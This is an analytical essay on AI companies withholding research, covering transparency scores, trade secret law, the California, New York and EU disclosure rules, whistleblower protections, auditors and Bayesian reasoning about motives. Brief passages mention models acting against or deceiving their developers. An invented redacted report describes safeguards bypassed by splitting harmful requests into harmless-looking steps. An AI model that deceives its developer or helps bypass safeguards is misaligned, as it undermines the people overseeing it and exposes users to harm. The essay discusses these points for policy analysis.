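| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Compared with 2024, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. The stricter indicators explain some of these declines, but some disclosures also stopped. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

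Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. The gap between IBM's and xAI's scores makes that plausible. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points for disclosing resources as the rest. Business customers may ask harder questions than people who use a free chatbot. IBM also isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it gives up less by describing how it builds its own.

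A company can release a model for download without disclosing how it was made. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open-weight models, but they scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

The index can't show why a company withheld something. A lab that hides its training method to prevent misuse loses the same points as one that hides it from competitors. Each indicator also counts equally, so a company can gain as much by disclosing its water use as by publishing its risk evaluations before release. A low score shows that the public is missing information, but readers have to check the individual indicators to see whether that information matters for safety.

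### Advances that stay inside the company

The public knows least about the models that companies use only in-house. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can do harm before outsiders can buy access. Staff could misuse it, it could act against its developer's wishes, or someone could steal it. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and protect whistleblowers much more strongly.

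*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) raises a similar concern about holding back a finished model until it passes safety tests. It warns against such delays unless the company also delays further development and its own use of the model, and gives Claude Mythos as an example. A delay protects the public from customers who would misuse the model. But if the company keeps using the model for research, its next system may be well advanced before outsiders have seen the current one.

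A delay in releasing a model matters more when research is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and at that pace four months of in-house use could put the company as far ahead of its public models as eight months would have earlier. The usual comparisons between open and closed models would miss this gap because they cover only released models.

Such a gap also affects who gains power from AI. If everyone has the same methods, Bostrom argues, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. Computing power is fairly widely spread, and governments can control it to some extent. A secret breakthrough could give one company or a small group an advantage that nobody else expects. Openness about capabilities would help governments decide when to intervene, and it would give other people time to prepare.

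Some gap between internal and public models is unavoidable, because a company has to run a model to find out whether it is safe to release. But the company doesn't have to keep the model's abilities secret from everyone while it tests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger comes from competitors learning how close they are to each other. A government agency isn't competing, so a company could tell it in confidence what an internal model can do without adding to that danger.

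## What disclosure laws require of a company that redacts

A company that publishes a secret training method loses its legal rights in the secret, so it has a reason not to publish, whatever it thinks about safety. Disclosure laws require companies to publish some information, but mainly documents about safety. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both let a company redact these documents for commercial reasons as well as for safety, as long as it explains the redactions.

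### The trade secret test

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by lawful means.

The training method that saves 40 percent of the computing power would pass this test if the lab limited access to it and bound its staff to confidentiality. A record of failed experiments might pass too, since it could save a rival months of work. A test result that only embarrasses the company is much less likely to pass, because a rival can't build anything with it.

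Publishing a trade secret ends its protection. IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016) quotes the rule that an owner who discloses the data to others "has lost the property interest in the data". The lab could announce the size of the saving and give up only that figure, but publishing its method would let every competitor use it.

The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who steals the method or breaks a promise to keep it secret, but can't stop a rival who discovers it independently or works it out from the product. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for federal juries in the western states, even facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, though the employee's own skills are not. A researcher who moves to a competitor may therefore use their general knowledge of how to train models, but not the former employer's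 secret methods.

The reasonable-measures requirement also encourages broad secrecy, because a lab that lets its researchers publish whatever they like will find it harder to prove that it protected its methods. DeepMind's approval system would help Google prove this, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

The federal definition of misappropriation covers people who disclose or use a secret they received under a duty to protect it, which implies that owners can share a secret in confidence without losing legal protection for it. Trade secret law therefore gives a company a good reason to keep research from the public, but a weaker one to refuse a confidential reader, such as the British committee that asked for METR's full report.

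### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A California Assembly committee analysis called the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

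Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish two kinds of document:

- **A frontier AI framework.** This describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses in-house. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.
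- **A transparency report for each new frontier model.** This summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

Other information goes to the state but not the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The public can't obtain the incident reports through California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's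 *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

A company may redact the documents it publishes under section 22757.12 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

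The list includes both competitive secrecy and safety, and doesn't require a company to rank them. It doesn't include reputation, so a company can't lawfully redact a bad test result merely because it is embarrassing. The acceleration argument isn't on the list either. A company could try to make that argument on public safety grounds, since the section doesn't define public safety. But it would seldom need to, because most training methods that could accelerate rivals are also trade secrets.

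### A redacted paragraph and its label

Suppose a large developer's draft transparency report contains this paragraph:

> The model completed seven of ten simulated attacks on a company network. Its safeguards failed when users split a request for help with an attack into small, harmless-looking steps. The model beat its predecessor mainly because of a new training method, which reuses the older model's mistakes as practice problems.

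The company wants to remove the sentences about the safeguards and the training method. The law prescribes no wording for the labels, but these should be enough:

> The model completed seven of ten simulated attacks on a company network. (We removed one sentence about a weakness in the model's safeguards, to protect public safety. We removed one sentence about a training method, to protect a trade secret.)

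A reader learns from the labels that the safeguards have a known weakness, but not how serious it is or whether the company has fixed it. By citing only safety for that sentence, the company has also claimed that the danger was reason enough to remove it. It has admitted a commercial reason for withholding the training method. Anthropic could have labelled its redactions to METR's report in the same way.

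The labels would reveal much less if the company wrote only that it had removed confidential information "to protect trade secrets and public safety". A reader couldn't tell which reason applied to which sentence. California's attorney general could argue that such a label doesn't properly describe the redactions, but the section doesn't expressly require a separate label for each passage. The company could also argue that a clearer label would help attackers, which would sometimes be true, since news that a weakness exists can be an idea hazard.

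The section also doesn't require the company to restore the text once the reason for removing it has passed. The company could fix the safeguards in a week and leave the sentence out permanently. The five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later investigation but gives the public no right to see it.

A company can also avoid the label by leaving the weakness out of its summary. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so the company would then have nothing to redact. A company could easily leave out of a summary a detail like Anthropic's doubt about whether its research speed had already doubled, which Anthropic omitted from the public version of its August risk report.

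The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would probably prohibit a summary that called broken safeguards reliable, but not one that was merely short. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), large developers that break these rules face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

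### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought it close to California's law. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's almost word for word, so the example above would need the same labels in New York.

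| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

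New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, a phrase that California's law lacks. More may depend on the state's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the act and has broad power to write rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that power to define a proper label.

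Both state laws could still lose their force. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws.

The European Union distinguishes more sharply between what companies give the regulator and what they publish. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, nearly always unredacted. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce a serious risk, and may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

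The AI Office can therefore read the sentence about the weak safeguards and judge whether the company had a good reason to hide it from everyone else. California's officials would see only the label that the public sees unless they investigated, but Californians are more likely to see a label at all. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* draws a related contrast between California's requirement to publish a framework and the EU's duties on how developers govern risk.

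### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who has read the unredacted text may know that a label is false. California's *SB 53* bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

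These protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most researchers. They also don't cover leaks to the press. A DeepMind scientist who objects to the embargo, or an OpenAI economist who thinks the company is suppressing a study of job losses, would have to look for protection elsewhere.

Federal trade secret law protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That would help an employee report a false safety statement, but usually not a withheld research paper, because withholding one is usually legal.

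New York's final act leaves out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

### The auditors promised in the White House Accord

An outside auditor could compare a redacted document with the original without waiting for an employee to come forward. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed with President Trump to hire an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.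 The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

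The accord also doesn't specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that a favourable report means little. These omissions are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from strict standards.

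Who reads the auditor's report matters more for redactions. Under the accord, the report goes to the board committee, and the auditor assesses whether the controls work. An auditor could do that well without considering whether the company had a good reason to withhold something from the public. METR's terms with Anthropic were better in this respect because METR could tell readers when its findings depended on redacted evidence.

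### Research that the rules don't reach

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to safety documents and incidents, so they don't cover most of the research that companies withhold. California's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with section 22757.12. METR published its own report, so the rule didn't require Anthropic to label what it had removed.

Mathematical discoveries that have hurt nobody, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, would not count as critical safety incidents on their own. Under New York's definition, which closely follows California's, an incident generally involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An unreleased model's ability to make such discoveries might belong in the developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but the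 public wouldn't see that summary.

If OpenAI released GPT-4 today, neither state's law would require it to publish the model's size, computing power or training method. An earlier California law does require developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, which would partly answer Schmidt's complaint about GPT-4. The EU goes further by requiring developers to keep technical documentation on a model's design, training and computing power, which the AI Office can demand. But that duty applies only to models on the European market, so it doesn't cover a method a company hasn't yet used in a product. None of these rules requires DeepMind to explain why a paper has to wait six months.

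## How an outsider can judge which motive applies

Companies don't have to explain why they withhold most of their research, so an outsider usually has to infer the motive from what a company does. The six questions work best on one decision at a time. Anthropic has withheld training methods, a cryptographic weakness and most of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research speed, and it may have had a different reason each time.

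Missing information shouldn't count for or against a company unless someone has asked the company for it. For example, nobody has reported whether DeepMind shows embargoed papers to regulators. But the House of Commons committee did ask Anthropic to explain each redaction, and Anthropic gave one explanation for all of them. That counts only slightly against Anthropic, because METR notes that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

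In the table, "either" means that a commercial motive and a safety motive would both produce that answer.

| Decision to withhold | Hazard or market value? | Who may see it? | What ends it? | Should rivals withhold too? | Cost and own use | Safety and embarrassing findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's delayed papers | Market value | Unknown | Up to six months, or never | No sign of it | Unhappy researchers, but uses the methods | Disputed |
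| Claude Mythos Preview | Hazard | Defenders, including rivals | Safeguards for general sale | Unknown | Two months of general sales | Published how few flaws had patches |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Hazard | US government | No stated end | Two rivals kept quiet together | Lost scientific credit, little use in products | Warned the public, hid the dates |
| GPT-2 | Hazard | Four research partners | Review after six months | Yes | Criticism, no product | Published |
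| GPT-4's design | Either | Unnamed third parties | No stated end | Yes, eventually | Criticism, but sells the model | Published risks, not training data |
| o1's raw reasoning | Either | Unknown | No stated end | Unknown | Complaints, but sells the model | Published tests, not raw reasoning |
| MIRI's research | Unclear | Unknown | A decision to release each result | Yes | Harder hiring and fundraising, no product | Withheld most safety research |
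| Anthropic's training methods | Either | METR, in part | No stated end | Unknown | Little cost, uses them in products | Publishes much safety research |
| METR's evidence on Anthropic | Either | METR but not, so far, Parliament | Under review, no date | Unknown | Little cost, uses the information | Conclusion published, most evidence redacted |

### How much weight each question deserves

The question that best separated the cases was whether the withheld material matched what is hazardous or what is commercially valuable. It put DeepMind's embargo and the cryptographic weaknesses at opposite ends. But the answer was "either" in four rows, most of which concern how a company builds or improves its models. Under the acceleration argument, anything that helps a rival is also a hazard, so the question can't separate the motives for that kind of research.

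Whether a company uses the material itself is also informative, but it partly repeats the first answer. In all five rows where the company builds or sells products with what it withholds, the first column contains "market value" or "either". An outsider who gives both answers full weight will be too confident. The cost to the company is separate evidence if a purely commercial company would not have accepted it.

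Who may see the material is potentially the best question for the "either" rows, because a regulator or evaluator can read a training method without competing with its owner. Unfortunately, it is also one of the questions that can least often be answered from the record. For o1 the answer is still unknown, but METR's evaluation of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, provides a clue. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from that evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, so METR must have read the kind of reasoning that OpenAI hid from o1's users. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI was hiding o1's reasoning from imitators or the general public, and less likely that it feared scrutiny.

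A stated plan to end the secrecy is moderate evidence of a safety motive if the timing depends on the hazard, as it did for GPT-2. The lack of a plan is only weak evidence against that motive, because the secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses has no end date either, even though the evidence for a safety motive is strong in that case.

How a company handles safety findings and embarrassing findings is mainly useful for detecting the third motive, reputation. In October 2026, METR reviewed a section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. Sixteen days later, METR published its study of Anthropic's research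 speed without most of the best evidence. If Anthropic mainly feared embarrassment, it would have had an obvious reason to redact the misalignment review.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because METR wrote the October review from the risk report alone and so had less confidential information to reveal. Also, if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders might never have learned that the review existed. Published reviews can make a company look more open than it is, because the ones it blocked aren't counted.

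The least weight should go to whether a company wants its rivals to withhold research too. Most companies' positions on this are unknown or vague, and a leading company can want everyone to keep quiet either for safety or to protect its lead. Wanting rivals not to publish research is also different from wanting them not to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptographic methods secret but defended further research of this kind, so they weren't asking competitors to stop looking for weaknesses. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have preferred them to stop.

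### Why stated reasons count for little

A company with either motive would cite safety, because safety sounds better than profit. Suppose 95 of 100 companies that withhold research for safety say so, and 80 of 100 that withhold it for profit also cite safety. An outsider who thought the two motives equally likely should, after hearing a company cite safety, raise the probability of a safety motive only from 50 percent to 54 percent (95/175).

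With the same invented figures, a company's failure to mention safety is much more informative than a mention of it. Only five of the safety-motivated companies would leave it out, compared with 20 of the commercial ones, so the probability of a safety motive falls to 20 percent. This is why Hassabis's remark about commercial pressure is better evidence of motive than assurances about safety would have been.

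Admissions like that are strong evidence when they hurt the speaker, but the same words can hurt a company with one audience and help it with another. White (2026) told the House of Commons committee that the redacted evidence was "highly commercially sensitive" and that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Both statements are awkward in front of a committee worried about safety, but investors can read them as signs that Anthropic has valuable secrets and that its research is getting faster. The company was planning what could be the largest share offering ever, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). White's letter is therefore weaker as an admission than Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety, which had no obvious benefit for OpenAI.

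An act that loses a company money can be better evidence of its motive than an admission, but the act has to bear on the decision in question. Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model suggests that the company will give up money for safety, which makes a safety motive more plausible for its other decisions but doesn't explain any particular redaction. There is also little public record of the pause. In the exchange recorded by UK Parliament, the MP David Reed treated the pause as fact, and the minister's answer didn't mention it.

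Confidential access is the strongest of the three for research on AI capabilities, since it removes most of the commercial risk and keeps most of the public benefit. But an outsider should check what the confidential reader could see, because a company can share a full document while withholding much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The risk report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research skills.

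### The counterfactual test

The most direct way to identify the deciding motive is to imagine the decision without each reason in turn. Would the company still withhold the research if secrecy brought it no commercial gain? And would it still withhold the research if publication were harmless? There are four possible results:

| | Would still withhold harmless research | Would publish harmless research |
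|---|---|---|
| **Would still withhold with no commercial gain** | Either reason was enough | Safety decided |
| **Would publish with no commercial gain** | Commerce decided | The company needed both reasons |

A lab with both motives can pass both halves of the test. Suppose the lab with the cheaper training method expects to lose $200 million in sales if rivals copy it. Its safety team, which can block any publication that would help people build dangerous models, has also blocked this one. The safety team would still block publication if the sales were not at risk, and the managers would still keep the method secret to protect sales if it were harmless.

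A company may have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold a method, either of which would be enough on its own. Its managers could then truthfully say that they would have withheld it for safety alone. They could say the same about commerce, but they have no reason to volunteer it. An outsider who hears the safety claim should therefore ask whether the company would publish the method if everyone agreed that it was safe.

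An outsider can sometimes compare a company's decision to withhold research with a similar decision where one of the possible reasons was absent. In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on the digital signature scheme HAWK and a reduced version of the cipher AES, which affected no system in production. It withheld its methods only for weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, so it seems to have withheld them because of the hazard.

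Google delayed a paper on night photography until the technique was in its phones. The paper was harmless, so the commercial motive is enough to explain the delay. MIRI had no sales to protect when it withheld research, but safety was not its only reason, because it also expected privacy to make its researchers more productive.

The acceleration argument is difficult to test in this way because the commercial and safety reasons for withholding both depend on what competitors could do with the research. A competitor who learns the training method can use it to take customers and to speed up the AI race. If the method becomes useless to competitors, both reasons disappear at once. The end of Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude was therefore weak evidence of the company's motives.

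The speed limit Amodei has proposed on AI improving itself could help an outsider tell the two motives apart. If governments everywhere enforced it, publishing a training method might still help competitors catch up, but it couldn't push the field past the limit. The safety reason for withholding the method would be weaker, while the commercial reason would be just as strong. If a company published more under the limit, that would be good evidence that its stated concern about acceleration was sincere. A company that published no more than before could still argue, sometimes correctly, that the limit could be evaded.

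### A worked example of updating on evidence

Most decisions to withhold research come with several clues to the motive, none of them conclusive. An outsider can combine them using Bayes' rule, starting with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplying those odds by how many times as likely each clue is under the first explanation as under the second.

Take an invented company that delays some of its papers. Before looking at the policy, an outsider thinks it equally likely that safety or commerce decided the matter, so the odds are 1 to 1. The outsider then learns two things:

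- **The rule covers only commercially strategic topics.** The outsider gives this a probability of 0.2 if safety decided and 0.7 if commerce did. Dangerous topics are sometimes the strategic ones too, which is why the first figure isn't zero.
- **The delay has a fixed expiry.** This has a probability of 0.3 under safety and 0.6 under commerce, since hazards rarely end on schedule.

The new odds of safety against commerce are

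1 × (0.2 / 0.7) × (0.3 / 0.6) = 1/7.

Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of 1/8, so the probability that safety was the deciding motive has fallen from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. After the first clue alone, it would have been 22 percent.

The conclusion also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. Someone who knew the company well and initially thought a safety motive was 80 percent likely would end at 36 percent, while someone who began at 20 percent would end at about 3 percent. Both should have become more suspicious, but they can still reasonably disagree.

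#### When the clues are not independent

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the clues are independent once the motive is known. A rule adopted for safety must be equally likely to have a fixed expiry whether or not it covers only strategic topics, and the same must hold for a rule adopted for commercial reasons.

The two clues could easily be related. Companies that limit a rule to strategic topics may usually copy a standard expiry date along with it, whatever their motive, perhaps because the same lawyer wrote both clauses. The expiry date would then add little to the first clue. Or a safety-minded company that has to use a narrow rule may take extra care to avoid a fixed date, in which case finding one is stronger evidence of a competitive motive than it would be if the clues were unrelated.

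In the table, the chance of a fixed expiry stays at 0.6 for a commercial company but changes for a safety-motivated company that already has the narrow rule.

| Chance of a fixed expiry under safety, given the narrow rule | Final probability that safety decided |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.3 (independent) | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.6 (the second clue adds nothing) | 22% |

So 12.5 percent is less exact than it appears. All of these results still favour the commercial motive. An outsider who can't estimate how closely the clues are related can at least report the range.

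#### Adding a mixed motive

The example also leaves out companies for which either reason would have been enough to withhold the research. If the outsider adds this as a third explanation, gives all three a starting probability of one in three, and assigns each clue a probability of 0.5 under the new explanation, the updated probabilities are about 8 percent for safety alone, 58 percent for commerce alone and 34 percent for either being enough.

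The chance that only safety was sufficient has fallen slightly, but the chance that safety would have been sufficient, with or without a commercial motive, is now 8 plus 34, or about 42 percent. The same evidence can therefore support very different answers to "Did they do it for safety?" and "Would they have done it for safety?", and many arguments about a company's sincerity are between people answering different questions.

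### Ways to misjudge a company

Nearly every AI company profits from keeping its methods secret, whatever its reasons, so profit is weak evidence of which motive applies. Critics often treat it as proof of bad faith anyway. Anthropic gained customers and publicity from restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but the model was also unusually good at turning software flaws into attacks. Profit is a reason to look for further evidence, and it becomes a serious clue when what a company withholds depends more on what makes money than on what is dangerous.

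Supporters make the opposite mistake when they treat a good safety record as proof of good faith. A company may be open only where openness does little harm to its business. Anthropic redacted nothing from the misalignment review, but we can infer little from this about why it redacted the evidence on research speed, because that evidence is worth much more to a competitor. Even complete sincerity wouldn't settle which motive applies, since sincere people can protect a commercial lead with a clear conscience, as Zarkesh argued.

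Staff at the same company may also disagree about why to withhold papers, so an outsider can easily misjudge the company by assigning it one motive. Suppose a product manager and a safety team review the same 100 papers, and either can block any of them. The product manager blocks 60 and the safety team blocks 20, with 15 papers on both lists. The company has withheld 65 papers, 45 for commercial reasons only, five for safety only and 15 for both.

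A journalist who interviews the safety team will hear about malware and may conclude that the policy is about safety. A researcher whose paper is among the 45 will call that a lie. Both describe their own experience accurately. Without the safety team's veto, the company would still withhold 60 papers, and without the product manager's, it would withhold 20. These figures describe the policy better than any single motive could. In real cases, it helps to find out who can refuse permission to publish and how often each of them does, since a spokesperson may never have met the people who decide.

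### Does motive matter if the effects are the same?

Some people think judging motives is a distraction, because withholding research has the same immediate effects whatever the motive. Soares took roughly this view when he applauded labs for publishing less about their capabilities. People who object on these grounds also argue that outsiders can't know a company's motives, so it would be better to measure and regulate the effects.

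This is right about past effects and about how to write rules. A good disclosure rule should work whichever motive a company has, because regulators will misjudge some companies' motives. If the law guaranteed that officials could read every redacted passage, they would have less need to know why a company had removed it.

Companies still make most decisions to withhold research at their own discretion, so knowing their motive helps predict what they will do when their commercial interests conflict with safety. Suppose a company has withheld a way to get past its chatbot's safeguards. Either motive has the same effect until the company launches a new chatbot that is immune, while thousands of hospitals still use the old one. A company that kept the secret to avoid losing customers can then publish the method and advertise the improvement, while one that kept it to prevent harm will wait until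 the hospitals have stopped using the old chatbot.

A commercial company may also withhold a paper that a safety-minded one would publish. Once everyone has fixed the flaw the paper describes, the safety-minded company has no reason to withhold it, but the commercial one might if the paper shows how it trains its safeguards. An outsider couldn't predict either decision just from knowing that both companies had been silent for six months.

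A defender of the objection could reply that incentives predict behaviour better than motives do, since a sincere company under enough financial pressure may act like any other, and its leaders can change. That is a reason to prefer recent evidence, and to trust what a company did the last time its interests and safety conflicted more than its founders' beliefs. Motive still matters because, under the counterfactual test, the deciding motive is whatever would change the decision. Someone who has identified it knows which future events are likely to make the company publish.

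### Documents to ask for

An outsider who can't question a company's managers under oath can still ask for records that would differ depending on the motive. Some of these records could be public, while others should be shown only to someone who agrees to keep them confidential.

- **A list of redactions, with a reason for each and a note on whether it affects the conclusions.** Sato's list for GPT-5 had just three items, including extra detail about an "assurance checklist", and Sato confirmed that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's table of evidence for the Anthropic study shows that an evaluator can do something similar even when the redactions matter a great deal.
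- **The redacted and unredacted versions, side by side.** Anthropic gave METR both drafts of its 2025 report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It shared an unredacted report again the next year, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the redactions for the public version. A regulator could ask for the same pair.
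- **An index of the non-public evidence behind the document.** This would cover material that the company never wrote into the draft and so never had to redact.
- **The publication rule itself.** The most useful parts are the topics it covers, the people who can refuse permission, and what ends a delay.
- **A log of delayed and refused papers.** Even without titles, it could give each paper's field, the reason for the delay and its length. If most delays end in the week a product ships, the log will show it.
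- **Dates.** An outsider needs to know when the company made a discovery, when it told the people at risk, and when it began to use the discovery itself. For a model, Brinsa singles out the day it became available to most of the company's staff, because that shows how long the company had it before the public did.
- **The evaluator's contract.** It should state whether the company can veto the report, redact it or turn down requests for information. It should also disclose payments and shareholdings. Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and a contract would let others check this.
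- **Notes from the meeting where the company decided.** These are the hardest to get and probably the most valuable, especially if someone wrote them before the decision became controversial. Sutskever's 2016 email is useful for the same reason. A regulator should ask for the whole set of notes, because a company that chooses which ones to hand over can choose the ones about safety.
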